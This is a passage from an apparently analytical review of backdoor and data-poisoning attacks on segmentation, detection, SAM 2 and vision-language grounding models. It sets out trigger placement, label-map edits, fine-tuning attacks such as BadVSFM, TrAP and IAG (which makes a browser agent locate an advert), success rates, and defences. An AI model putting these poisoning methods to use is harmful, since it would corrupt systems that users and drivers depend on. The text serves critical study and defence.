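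Such a trigger can work because a segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to help classify it, which researchers call context aggregation. A grey patch, for example, could be road, wall or the side of a van, depending on what is around it. DeepLabV3, one of the networks in the experiments, aggregates context using filters with gaps. A normal 3 × 3 filter combines nine adjacent points. If the points are $r$ steps apart, they span $2r + 1$ positions in each direction, or 25 when $r$ is 12. The filters work on a shrunken version of the image, so if that version is an eighth of the original size, 12 steps correspond to 96 pixels. A sticker 96 pixels away from a car can therefore feed directly into the calculation of the car's class. In the poisoned images, car pixels with Hello Kitty nearby are always labelled "road", so training strengthens the connections that carry this signal.

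The signal weakens with distance, so Lan and colleagues tried placing the trigger as close to the victim as possible in the training images. They measure the distance from the trigger's centre $c$ to the nearest victim pixel:

$$d = \min_{p \in V} \|c - p\|_2$$

In the street photograph, the car's right edge is at x = 380, so a trigger centred at (420, 240) would be about 40 pixels from the car. The attacker calculates this distance for every permitted position and uses the position where it is smallest.

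Their other improvement doesn't depend on where the trigger is. In each poisoned image, the attacker also picks 50,000 pixels at random from outside the victim class and gives each one the label of some other class in the same image. The model can't predict these labels individually, but it can reduce its loss by learning which classes are present, which requires information from the whole image. A model that uses more of the image should also be more sensitive to a distant trigger. The attack was weaker when the random pixels had no label or all had one fixed class, which supports this explanation because neither variant trains the model to use more of the image.

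The table shows success rates in per cent for DeepLabV3 when 5 per cent of Cityscapes' 2,975 training images, or about 149, are poisoned. The columns give the distance in pixels between the trigger and the victim at test time.

| Training method | 0–60 | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at a random position | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Trigger next to the victim | 82.5 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
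| Random pixel labels | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Trigger next to the victim, plus random labels | 94.2 | 60.2 | 53.0 | 46.3 |

Training with nearby triggers helped only when the trigger was also nearby at test time. At longer distances, this strategy did worse than random placement, even in combination with random labels. Lan and colleagues suspect that a model first learns the easy connection to a nearby trigger, and that further training then does little to teach it a longer one.

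The advantage of random labels shrinks as the poisoning rate rises. At 20 per cent, all three basic methods succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time. Lan and colleagues present the lower poisoning rate as a gain in stealth, but 50,000 pixels are almost a tenth of a Cityscapes image at the size they used (512 × 1024). The attacker poisons fewer images but leaves each poisoned label map visibly speckled.

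The trigger also had to be fairly large. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, a 25-pixel trigger had practically no effect, while a 55-pixel trigger succeeded 73 per cent of the time. Replacing the Hello Kitty trigger with an apple or a conference logo made little difference.

For a physical test, Lan and colleagues printed the trigger on a sheet 84 centimetres square, placed it on roads, trees and posts, and took 265 frames from videos of the scenes. The three basic methods succeeded on 60, 64 and 64 per cent of car pixels. With pasted triggers and a 10 per cent poisoning rate, the same methods had reached 72, 87 and 95 per cent, so most of the benefit of the two improvements disappeared outdoors. Nobody had annotated the frames by hand, so the correct labels came from an unpoisoned DeepLabV3.

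Some figures in the paper's appendix are very unlikely to be independent measurements. The appendix repeats the distance test for two more networks and for VOC, but many of its rows are fixed multiples of the DeepLabV3 rows. For example, with 5 per cent poisoning and random placement, the figures for SegFormer, a transformer, are 1.32 times DeepLabV3's at all four distances. Seven mean IoU scores for VOC also match seven scores for Cityscapes to the second decimal, in the same order. Other groups have repeated the basic attack with success rates of 83 per cent and above, but the claim that random labels make distance almost irrelevant is supported only by the results for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes.

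### Adding the target's usual surroundings

Context can also weaken an attack. Road normally appears as a wide, flat region next to pavements and cars. If an attacker relabels a cyclist as road, the label map contains a tall, narrow strip of road in front of a building, which conflicts with what the model learns from the clean images. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the weakness of simple relabelling to this conflict, and *ConSeg*, from July 2025, is designed to reduce it.

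The attacker first counts which classes most often share an image with the target class. For road in Cityscapes, the top five are unlabelled background, pavement, car, person and terrain. The attacker changes the rider's pixels to "road", then picks four of those pixels at random for each of the five classes and relabels them as that class. This second step changes about 20 pixels, all inside the rider, although the paper describes it as rebuilding the context around the rider. The trigger is a real object, such as a motorcycle, which the attacker cuts out of one image and pastes into others along with its correct labels.

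The experiments used three network designs, each with two backbones (the parts that extract features from the image), and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six networks.

| Attack | Cityscapes: rider to road | BDD100K: person to pavement | VOC: person to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relabelling, as in Li and colleagues' work | 84.1 | 80.8 | 85.5 |
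| Influencer attack | 98.5 | 87.7 | 96.0 |
| *ConSeg* | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.7 |

By these figures, *ConSeg* is about 14 points better than simple relabelling, slightly less than the 15.55 points the paper reports. It clearly beats the Influencer attack only on BDD100K, a set of American driving scenes.

The comparison with simple relabelling changes both the labels and the trigger, because the older attack used buildings already in the scene as its trigger. Abbasi and colleagues also compared *ConSeg* with and without the extra labels under otherwise identical conditions, and the labels helped the attack on every network. It is still surprising that 20 pixels matter so much in a map of 65,536, although a rider may cover only a few hundred pixels at that size. Using one to three extra classes made little difference, but the success rate rose by about 5 points with a fourth and again with a fifth.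 The main results do not include the spread over repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The models were also rather poor. Their mean IoU on clean images was between 21 and 47 per cent, compared with about 73 for the DeepLabV3 that Lan and colleagues trained on Cityscapes. A poor model may label many riders as road anyway, and the results don't include how often this happened with an unpoisoned model or on images without the trigger. Those controls would be useful because the success rate stayed between 94.1 and 94.5 per cent when the researchers replaced the training motorcycle with six others, three from another dataset. This could mean that the model had learned to respond to motorcycles in general, or that it mislabelled riders whether or not a trigger was there.

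### BADSEG: searching for triggers and class pairs

The attackers described so far picked their triggers and classes by hand. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) automates both choices with a method called BADSEG. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model, only some similar images to train a substitute. The paper also divides attacks into four categories by whether the victim and target are objects or background.

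The attacker uses the substitute to search a list of options for the trigger's shape, size, position, number and strength. Ordinary training methods can't choose between separate options such as a circle and a square, because they work by small, continuous adjustments. BADSEG therefore blends all the options, giving each a weight, and gradually concentrates the weight until one option dominates.

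To choose the classes, the attacker averages the substitute's internal description of all pixels of class $i$ to get a class centre $\mu_i$, and then measures the distance between centres:

$$d(i,j) = \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|_2$$

A short distance means the network represents the two classes similarly, so it should be easier to turn one into the other. The closest pair was building and vegetation, followed by car and road. The rankings from different networks agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.78 and almost 1, so the substitute doesn't have to match the victim's design.

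The main experiments used BDD100K. The paper doesn't state a poisoning rate for them, but the results match those it lists elsewhere for 20 per cent. Each cell below gives the success rate and then the mean IoU on clean images, both in per cent.

| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 93.5 / 62.7 | 90.9 / 50.5 | 93.7 / 57.4 |
| Car to road | 94.3 / 63.1 | 93.3 / 57.8 | 91.0 / 57.9 |
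| Road to car | 98.4 / 62.6 | 97.8 / 49.8 | 95.9 / 58.7 |
| Pavement to road | 93.2 / 62.8 | 93.2 / 49.1 | 90.5 / 57.4 |
| No poisoning | – / 63.2 | – / 58.9 | – / 60.6 |

Success rates were high throughout. On ConvNeXt-T, they stayed between 88 and 93 per cent at a poisoning rate of only 5 per cent. Three transformer networks were about as vulnerable, at 90 to 98 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the method to single objects and to a model that segments on request.

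The attacks largely preserve ConvNeXt-T's accuracy. The paper concludes the same about PSPNet, but three of the four attacks cut its clean mean IoU by 8 to 10 points, enough for an owner to notice by comparing it with an unpoisoned model.

The search may contribute little. With the other settings fixed, four trigger shapes had success rates within 3 points of one another in every category, and some options the search rejected did slightly better than the ones it chose. In two of the four categories, the main results match a different trigger from the one the search reportedly selected.

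### How much the trigger's position matters

Zhang and colleagues also repeated three earlier attacks using the ConvNeXt-T model and the BDD100K dataset. Li and colleagues' black-line attack succeeded on 18 per cent of pixels, the object-free attack on 79 per cent, the Influencer attack on 83 per cent and BADSEG's own car-to-road attack on 94 per cent. All four aim to turn an object into background, so the large differences probably come more from the triggers than from the edits to the label map.

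The figure for the black line is surprisingly low, since Li and colleagues had reported about 80 per cent for a similar edit on ADE20K. Lan and colleagues also got a lower figure, 35 per cent, with a black line at the top of Cityscapes images and a 5 per cent poisoning rate. The lower figures may be because both later tests used street scenes, where a line along the top edge is far from most cars.

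BADSEG puts its trigger at the centre of the car, which gives it an advantage over the Influencer attack. When Zhang and colleagues moved the trigger to a random place on the car, the success rate fell from 94 to 89 per cent, and when they put it outside the car, the rate fell to 70 per cent. The Influencer attack, which always has its trigger outside the victim, reached 83 per cent in their tests. An attacker who can't touch the car may therefore do better with the older Influencer attack.

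Turning cars into people depended much less on the trigger's position, with a success rate of 90 per cent even when the trigger was outside the car. For pavement, the main problem was coverage, since pavement can stretch across the whole picture and much of it lies far from any one trigger. A single trigger changed only 49 per cent of the pavement pixels, but five spread over the image changed 93 per cent.

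Lan and colleagues, however, found that moving their trigger onto the victim made almost no difference (62 per cent in both cases at a 5 per cent poisoning rate). Their trigger had a fixed size of 55 pixels, whereas BADSEG's is a small fraction of the car's width. A tiny trigger on a distant car probably has little influence beyond its immediate surroundings.

The effect of a transformer's design may also depend on the trigger's position. Lan and colleagues found SegFormer easier to poison than DeepLabV3 (82 against 62 per cent at a 5 per cent poisoning rate) and attribute this to SegFormer's ability to combine information from the whole image. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same ability dilutes a small local trigger, making two of their transformers slightly harder to poison. Both explanations could be right, since Lan and colleagues placed the trigger away from the victim, while Zhang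 and colleagues placed it on the victim.

### Similar classes or plenty of examples

BADSEG's choice of class pairs is based on the assumption that similarity between classes makes an attack easier. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping "road" as the target class and varying the victim class. These are the success rates on BDD100K, in per cent.

| Train | Motorcycle | Rider | Truck | Person | Bus | Bicycle | Car |
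|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 94.3 |

The attack almost completely failed on trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trains in the dataset, but they also show that the attack works better when the victim class is more similar to road. The two explanations are hard to separate because rare classes also tend to be less similar to road.

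Another of their experiments suggests that similarity matters less. With "car" as the victim, they tried 18 target classes, from road to sky to bicycle, and the success rate was always between 90.6 and 94.3 per cent. If similarity were decisive, turning cars into sky should have been much harder than turning them into road. The choice of target changed the success rate by less than 4 percentage points, while the choice of victim changed it by 93. To settle the question, someone would have to poison only as many cars as there are trains.

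How the attacker selects the images may also matter. *ConSeg* poisons only images that contain the victim class, so at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, all of the nearly 300 poisoned Cityscapes images show riders. If an attacker adds triggers to images at random, most of the poisoned images may contain no rider, and the model cannot learn from those to label riders as road. This could partly explain why the reported success rates for turning riders into road differ so much: 41 per cent for BADSEG, 64 per cent for the basic Influencer attack at a 15 per cent poisoning rate, and 95 to 100 per cent for *ConSeg*. The studies also used different triggers, image sizes and networks.

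Another explanation, from Lan and colleagues, is that classes which normally touch are easier to confuse. Their attack made the model label 92 per cent of building pixels as sky and 93 per cent of pavement pixels as road, compared with 75 per cent of person pixels as road. But buildings and pavements cover far more of a street scene than people do, so the number of examples could account for this result too.

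### Why mean IoU hardly moves

A model can label 94 per cent of the attacked pixels as the attacker wants and still have nearly the same mean IoU as before. Clean images don't activate the backdoor, and the score for triggered images leaves out the victim pixels, so even a perfect attack would not change the score on either kind of image.

Even a score that included the victim pixels would fall less than one might expect. Suppose a model with 19 classes segments everything correctly, and the test images contain 7,000 pixels of car and 93,000 of road. The trigger turns all the car pixels into road. The IoU for cars drops from 1 to 0, and the IoU for road drops to 93,000/100,000, or 0.93. The other 17 classes don't change, so mean IoU falls by

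$$\frac{1 + 0.07}{19} \approx 0.056,$$

or 5.6 points, although every car has disappeared.

The success rates in the attack papers are all based on pixel counts, so they don't show how many cars vanish completely. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues instead defines success for segmentation as the share of images in which the intended error occurs, which would come closer to showing this.

Clean mean IoU is also little help in judging whether the poisoning had any effect. In the experiment with eight victim classes, it was 61.9 per cent for the attack on trains, which failed, and 63.1 per cent for the attack on cars, which succeeded. The lowest score, 59.4 per cent, came from the attack on bicycles and was 3.8 points below that of the unpoisoned model. A drop of that size in a mean over 19 classes could come from ordinary variation between training runs or from the complete loss of one class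 that previously had an IoU of 72 per cent, and only the scores for individual classes would show which.

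## Instance masks and models that take prompts

Because instance annotations record both separate objects and their outlines, they allow some attacks that neither boxes nor label maps allow alone.

### Class, box and mask

The annotation of one object is a triple,

$$a = (c, b, m),$$

with $c$ for the class, $b$ for the bounding box and $m$ for the set of pixels that belong to the object. The image's annotation is a list of such triples. In the street photograph with two cars, the red car's triple contains the class "car", the box (260, 195, 380, 285) and 7,000 pixels, and the blue car has its own triple with 3,000 pixels. Normally $b$ is the smallest rectangle that contains $m$.

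| Goal | Edit to the list | On the street photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Change the class | $(c, b, m)$ becomes $(t, b, m)$ | The red car becomes a bus with the same outline |
| Erase one instance | Remove its triple | The red car goes and the blue car stays |
| Invent an instance | Add $(t, b', m')$ | A pedestrian appears on empty road |
| Distort a mask | $(c, b, m)$ becomes $(c, b, m')$ | The red car loses its front half |
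| Merge neighbours | Replace two triples with one whose mask is $m_1 \cup m_2$ | Two cars become one |
| Split an instance | Replace one triple with two that share out its pixels | One car becomes two |

Merging the masks of two cars or splitting the mask of one doesn't change the semantic label map, because every pixel involved is still labeled "car". These edits therefore wouldn't affect the training of a semantic segmentation model, but they would matter for software that counts or tracks vehicles.

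The standard score for instance segmentation is mask AP, which is average precision with the IoU computed on masks. If the model merges the two cars into one mask of 10,000 pixels, that mask has an IoU of 0.7 with the red car and 0.3 with the blue one. At a threshold of 0.5, this counts as finding the red car and missing the blue one. If the model splits the red car into parts of 4,000 and 3,000 pixels, the larger part has an IoU of 0.57 with the car and counts as correct, while the smaller part counts as a false alarm. These figures are calculated from the definitions, not measured in an experiment.

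### When the mask and the box disagree

A search for poisoning attacks on Mask R-CNN, or on instance segmentation in general, found only work on semantic segmentation. The search did not cover YOLO's segmentation models, Mask2Former (a transformer that predicts masks directly), medical images or panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates objects. Dedicated studies may exist in those areas. But Abbasi and colleagues list object detection, semantic segmentation and face recognition as the harder tasks that attackers have turned to, and they also omit instance segmentation. The effect of a poisoned triple on Mask R-CNN therefore has to be derived from the model's design.

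Mask R-CNN predicts masks only inside the boxes it has found, so an attacker who suppresses the car's box also removes its mask. If the attacker deletes the car's triple from the training data, the mask loss excludes the regions on the car, and the mask branch learns nothing false about cars. The backdoor would then lie entirely in the components that Mask R-CNN shares with Faster R-CNN. Disappearance attacks on Faster R-CNN should therefore also work on Mask R-CNN, which should have the same partial resistance to them.

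Relabelling should also work much as it does for boxes. Mask R-CNN predicts a separate mask for each class and outputs the one for the class it has chosen. If the attacker relabels a car as a bus, the model learns its "bus" mask for that region from the car's true outline. It would then classify the car as a bus but still mask it accurately.

The effect of a distorted mask depends on whether the attacker adds pixels or removes them. For each region, the training target is the part of the annotated mask that lies inside the region, resampled to a grid of 28 × 28 cells. On the car's box of 120 × 90 pixels, one cell covers about 4.3 × 3.2 pixels, so much finer changes would mostly be lost. If the attacker extends the mask 60 pixels onto the road and leaves the box alone, the region cuts off nearly all of the addition. If the attacker deletes the front half of the mask, the model can learn to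 draw a full-size box with a half-empty mask. A mask that lies entirely outside its box gives an empty target, which would teach the model to report a car in the right place but assign it no pixels, an error that a test of the boxes alone would not detect.

All this assumes that the training software reads boxes and masks separately. If the software computes boxes from masks, as Lin and colleagues did for COCO, a mask covering half an object would produce a box covering only that half, so the attack would also shift the object's apparent location. Mask2Former doesn't use a box to cut off a mask that spills onto the road, so enlarged masks may be a bigger problem for that model.

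### Evidence from faulty annotations

The closest measurements come from research on careless annotation. In *Sfumato Supervision*, Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin (2024) corrupted COCO's instance annotations with one type of error at a time and trained a model on each version. They used no trigger and did not choose the errors to serve an attacker's goal. The table gives average precision as a percentage.

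| Error in the training annotations | Mask AP | Box AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 31.9 |
| Masks shrunk | 20.9 | 25.2 |
| Masks enlarged | 22.9 | 28.3 |
| Masks shrunk or enlarged at random | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| Masks shifted, typically by 4 pixels | 25.1 | 28.8 |
| 20% of objects given a related class | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| 20% of objects left out | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| Neighbours merged | 28.0 | 28.7 |

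The rows aren't equally severe, since the class errors and omissions affected a fifth of the objects and the changes of shape probably affected far more. Comparing consistent errors with random ones is more useful. Shrinking the masks lowered average precision by 9 points and enlarging them lowered it by 7, but a random mixture of the two lowered it by only 2. The model seems to have learned the consistent bias, while opposite errors largely cancelled out. This suggests that a poisoner could use consistent errors to teach a model distorted masks. Small objects were affected most. With shrunken masks, their average precision fell from 16.4 to 5.7 per cent, compared with a fall from 42.2 to 38.5 for large objects.

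Kimhi and colleagues also found that the ranking of two models can depend on who annotated the test images. They compared COCO's original masks with a more careful set based on LVIS, a second annotation of the same photographs. When tested on the careful masks, a model trained on careful masks scored 30.9 per cent and a model trained on the originals scored 30.5. When tested on the original masks, the first model scored 28.3 and the second 29.8. A deliberate distortion could therefore improve the score if one company draws both the training and the test masks.

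Missing and merged objects would not look suspicious either. In the categories that LVIS verified, COCO's annotators missed 24.6 per cent of the objects, and 1.6 per cent of the COCO masks covered merged objects. Rare classes may be the easiest to damage. Li, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels*, found that wrong annotations hamper the learning of rare categories and lower overall performance.

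Some related work poisons images to protect them. *UnSeg* (2024) trains a generator that adds noise to photographs so that anyone who takes them can't use them to train a segmentation model. The method doesn't target any particular object or class.

### One car among several

The best evidence that a trigger can single out one object comes from semantic segmentation. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang and colleagues put the trigger on chosen cars and relabelled only those cars' pixels. These are the success rates in per cent.

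| Cars attacked in the image | Car to person | Car to road |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Three | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| All | 93.5 | 94.3 |

Three transformer networks gave similar success rates, at 89 to 91 per cent. When the poisoning rate was lowered to 5 per cent, the success rate was still 85 per cent.

These models assign a class to each pixel without separating one car from another, so the success rates count pixels. Mask R-CNN assigns one class to each detected object, so the same attack would probably either change the label of the whole object or fail. These figures therefore don't give the success rate for an instance segmentation model.

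The success rate also doesn't measure whether the neighbouring cars are still labelled as cars, as they should be. The only check on them is the mean IoU over all the pixels not under attack. When the attack turned one car into a person, this mean was 62.3 per cent with the trigger and 64.1 per cent on clean images. Because the mean covers 19 classes, that gap of 1.8 points could come from a fall of 34 points in the IoU for cars alone. When the attack turned one car into road, the gap was only 0.35 points, equivalent to about 7 points for a single class, so that attack seems to have affected only its target.

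The evidence for the conditional attack, which should work only on red cars with the trigger, has a similar gap. The results contain no separate figure for blue cars with the trigger, so they don't show whether the model learned the colour condition. When 1 per cent of the training samples met the condition and carried the trigger, 95 per cent of the attacked pixels became "person" in one test and 90 per cent became "road" in another.

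### A mask without a class

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) has no list of classes. The user gives it an image and a prompt, which can be a point, a box or a mask, and it returns the mask of the object there. A training example consists of an image $x$, a prompt $r$ and a mask $m$, and the attacker changes it to

$$(x, r, m) \;\to\; (T(x), r, m'),$$

where $T$ adds the trigger. With no class to change, the attacker can distort the mask, erase it ($m' = \varnothing$) or invent one where there is no object. The attacker also doesn't know which prompt the user will choose. A click on the car's roof, a click on its door and a box around the whole car must all produce the same wrong mask.

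Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to the smallest version of SAM 2, which also handles video. They altered both images and masks in LabPics, a collection of 2,187 photographs of chemistry experiments. They report success rates of 91.3 per cent for distorting masks, 90.8 for erasing them and 91.7 for inventing them. But they define success by counting pixels assigned to a target class, and SAM doesn't assign classes. They don't give another definition for SAM, so the success rate for distorting masks is ambiguous.

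In a more detailed study, *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary poisoning hardly works on SAM 2. They tried four standard triggers on video, poisoning 5 per cent of the data with an empty mask as the target output. The success rate never exceeded 4 per cent, and it was zero with box and mask prompts.

Their explanation is that the prompt keeps directing the model to the true object. They compared the training updates that a clean frame and its triggered copy produce in the image encoder, the part that turns a frame into features. Under ordinary poisoning, the two updates mostly pointed in similar directions, so the encoder had little reason to treat the trigger as special. The researchers' own attack, BadVSFM, takes control of fine-tuning and forces the two apart. It first trains the encoder $f$ to minimise

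$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_{\text{trig}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{trig}}} \|f(x) - f'(x_{\text{target}})\|^2 + \frac{1}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{clean}}} \|f(x) - f'(x)\|^2,$$

where $f'$ is the encoder of a clean model. Every frame with the trigger then gets nearly the same features as one image of the attacker's choice, and clean frames keep their usual features. After that, BadVSFM trains the decoder, which draws the mask, to turn those features into an empty mask for every type of prompt.

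The table gives results on DAVIS, a collection of short videos, using a solid patch as the trigger. The success rate is the share of frames with an empty mask, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Success, point | Success, box | Success, mask | Clean mean IoU, point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 64.2 |
| Ordinary poisoning | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 54.8 |
| Decoder stage only | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 51.2 |
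| Encoder stage only | 94.4 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Both stages | 93.0 | 92.2 | 48.3 | 55.6 |

The encoder stage creates the backdoor, and the decoder stage mostly repairs the damage to normal use. A blended random texture worked better than the patch, with 95, 94 and 66 per cent for the three prompts. Mask prompts resist the attack best because the user gives the model the correct mask for the first frame, which is much of the answer.

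The researchers' claim that BadVSFM largely preserves clean performance is true in comparison with ordinary poisoning, but with point prompts the mean IoU was almost 9 points below that of the unpoisoned model. They also tried to replace the object's mask with a circle in the middle of the frame. The average IoU between the prediction and the circle was 42 per cent with point prompts and 15 per cent with mask prompts. Because these figures measure overlap, they can't be compared with the share of empty masks.

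The two studies disagree about whether poisoned data alone can backdoor SAM 2. Part of the disagreement may come from the video study's test, which counts a frame with a single leftover pixel as a failure. The video study also put its trigger patch in a corner of the frame, while *Poisoning the Pixels* searched for an effective trigger and, in its attacks on objects, placed it on the object. The video study is the stronger evidence because it defines success and compares its results with an unpoisoned model. The claim that someone could backdoor SAM 2 just by contributing data rests on three figures from one dataset.

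A compromised SAM could also poison other models, because people use it to annotate images. Kimhi and colleagues had SAM 2 draw masks from a single point at the centre of each object, and it often selected only a part, such as a shirt instead of a person. A model trained on those masks had a mask AP of 26.2 per cent, compared with 30.9 for the careful masks, so the annotation tool's errors carried over. If the tool had a backdoor that erased masks, objects would be missing from the annotations of every training photograph that contained the trigger, as a disappearance attack requires. No experiment has tested whether a backdoor would spread this way.

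### A class given in words

Grounding DINO and GLIP are detectors that accept class names as text. The user types "cat. dog. horse." and the model returns boxes whose visual features match one of the words, so it can find classes that nobody annotated for it. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) defines the attacker's goals as they would be for an ordinary detector, except that the target class is text that the user types.

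These models learn from huge sets of images and text, which few attackers could poison effectively. Raj and Arora therefore assume that a user pays a company to adapt the trained model to the user's own small dataset. The company keeps the model's weights fixed and trains about 200,000 additional parameters, which it inserts into the image and text branches as learned prompts. Their attack, TrAP, trains these prompts and the trigger patch together to minimize the sum of a clean loss and a poisoned loss. The patch starts at a fifth of the object's width and height and later shrinks to a tenth, because a large patch is easier to learn.

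On six small datasets, TrAP made Grounding DINO misclassify 75 to 100 per cent of the attacked objects. Training only the text prompts achieved at most 33 per cent, and training only the image prompts achieved 26 to 100 per cent. On GLIP, the paper's main results range from 84 to 100 per cent, but its appendix lists 77 per cent instead of 89 for one dataset.

The perfect score comes from a mushroom dataset with only five test images. It also seems to involve the double detections that *BadDet+* found in older attacks. The dataset has two classes, and the mAP on images with the trigger was still 82.3 per cent. Even if the average precision for the target class was 100 per cent, it was at least 64.6 per cent for the other class. The detector was therefore still producing boxes with the true class, though perhaps with low confidence.

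The success rate is close to meaningless for disappearance attacks, as Raj and Arora warn. Training only the text prompts had a success rate of 100 per cent on a vehicle dataset, yet the average precision for buses was 78.6 per cent with and without the trigger. The detector presumably gave buses a confidence below 0.5 in both cases, so they all counted as missing. Average precision is more informative. TrAP lowered it from 83.5 to 6.8 per cent on the vehicle dataset, but only from 39.8 to 35.2 per cent on aerial photographs, where the success rate was 90 per cent.

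Because the target is text, the attack depends on its wording. In the vehicle test, the trigger made the detector report 79 per cent of other vehicles as "Bus". The rate fell to 71 per cent when the user typed "Buses" instead, 49 per cent with "Omnibus" and 4 per cent with "A Bus". The trigger still did a lot of damage with "A Bus", where the mAP was 62.9 per cent on clean images and 29.4 per cent on images with the trigger. Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could reduce this dependence on wording by training on several wordings.

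### Locating the wrong object

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also locate objects. If a user asks for "the boy on the left", the model writes out the coordinates of a box. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *IAG*, built a backdoor that makes the model locate a different object, which the attacker chooses separately for each image. The box can fit a real object perfectly and still be wrong, because the user asked for something else. In their main example, an AI agent that operates a web browser is told to find a button but locates an advertisement instead.

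To create a poisoned example, the attacker takes an image with several annotated objects, writes a question about one of them and gives the box of another as the answer. A fixed trigger couldn't tell the model which object to return, so a small network $G$ computes a faint pattern from the image and from a description of the attacker's object:

$$x' = x + G(x, z_o)$$

Here $z_o$ is a numerical representation of the description. The attacker trains $G$ and the vision-language model together and publishes the model for others to download. At test time, the attacker must alter the whole image before the model receives it.

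With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 35 to 68 per cent of the time on three RefCOCO-family datasets of everyday photographs, depending on the model and the dataset. An attack counted as successful if the returned box had an IoU above 0.5 with the attacker's object. On web screenshots, where a page can contain hundreds of possible targets, the rate was 26 to 35 per cent, even though the box's centre only had to fall inside the target. Li and colleagues attribute the modest rates to the many objects and descriptions the model had never seen in training. A model that located random objects hit the right one at most 9 per cent of the time.

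The attack needed the backdoor. When the researchers trained only the pattern generator and attacked clean models, the success rate was between 4 and 18 per cent. The new generator had a smaller advantage on simple photographs, where Imperio, an older attack on image classifiers that they adapted, came close (65.5 against 66.9 per cent in one comparison) and in one case did better.

The attackers in these studies all write false annotations, but most of them also control part of the training.

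| Attack | What the user supplies | False annotation | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning the Pixels*, single car | An image | A label map with one car relabelled | Some training images and label maps |
| *Poisoning the Pixels*, SAM 2 | An image and a prompt | A distorted, empty or invented mask | Some training images and masks |
| BadVSFM | A video and a point, box or mask | An empty mask or a circle | Fine-tuning |
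| TrAP | An image and class names | A box with the wrong class, or no box | Prompt tuning |
| IAG | An image and a description | The box of another object | Fine-tuning and publication of the model |

With TrAP, the company adds the triggers and changes the annotations during training. The user's dataset can therefore be clean, and checking every image and box in it would not reveal the attack.

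## Finding and removing the poison

Defenders can look for poison in the training data, the finished model or the images the model receives in use. They can also retrain a suspect model to try to weaken a backdoor. Each approach is harder with detectors than with classifiers because a backdoor can cause more kinds of error. A backdoored classifier with 80 classes outputs a wrong class, so a scanner can test each of the 80 in turn. A backdoored detector might mislabel a car, miss it, put its box in the wrong place or report a car that isn't there, and the effect may depend on where the trigger is.

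Many of the papers rate a defence by its AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image (or model) gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Patches in the training images

*AutoDetect*, from September 2025, searches training images for patches using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary COCO photographs, the network rebuilds ordinary scenes well but artificial patches badly. The researchers slide a 25 × 25 pixel window over each 320 × 320 image and average the rebuilding error at every position. They fit a normal distribution to the errors on clean images, then flag any image whose worst window falls in the upper tail, for example the top 5 per cent. The defender therefore needs some clean images of the right kind, though 99 were enough for a small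 collection of military and civilian vehicles.

With a colourful 25-pixel patch, the AUROC was 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on VOC and 0.941 on the vehicles. Three methods from factory inspection, where the normal images all look alike, scored about 0.5 on COCO.

The patch in that test was exactly as large as the window. With a 15-pixel patch, the AUROC on COCO fell to 0.53, and with a 10-pixel patch it fell to 0.50. Matching the window to the patch raised these scores only to 0.83 and 0.63. The authors doubt that such small patches could poison a detector. In their own attack experiments, though, the 10-pixel patch had a 39 per cent success rate against YOLOv10 at a poisoning rate of 30 per cent, the highest of any patch size. They suspect that the wrong labels caused many of those errors and the patch caused few, so it is still unclear whether patches this small can poison a detector.

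Half of the test images were poisoned, which is far more than a defender would normally face. On VOC, the method sorted 95 per cent of images correctly. Suppose it missorts 5 per cent of both clean and poisoned images, and 50 images in a set of 1,000 are poisoned. It would then flag about 48 poisoned images and 48 clean ones, few enough to check by hand, and let two or three poisoned images through. Nobody retrained a detector on the filtered data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining poison would still work. Some attacks need very little poison. In one, the hidden T-shirt pictures made up 0.14 per cent of the dataset.

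The test also covered only one attack, global misclassification. Because the method doesn't use the annotations, it can't detect an attack that changes only them.

### False boxes in the annotations

A dataset's owner could check the annotations by training a detector on part of the dataset and running it on the rest. A confident "person" prediction with no annotation nearby suggests a missing annotation. Poor overlap between a predicted box and the annotated one suggests that the annotated box is misplaced, and a mismatch between their classes suggests a wrong label.

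Checking each tenth of the data with a detector trained on the other nine-tenths should work well for careless mistakes, which are scattered. Deliberate errors follow a rule, and the detector may learn it. If most people under umbrellas are labeled "stop sign", the detector will probably report stop signs in the held-out tenth too, so its output will match the false annotations. A detector trained on data from another source wouldn't have this problem, as long as it uses the same classes.

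Small changes in box size are harder to catch with either detector. Koda and Morikawa added 5 per cent to boxes for their watermark, and honest annotators can easily disagree by that much. When Koda and Morikawa tested the effect of correcting those boxes, they assumed that the thief could find them and didn't test a way to do so.

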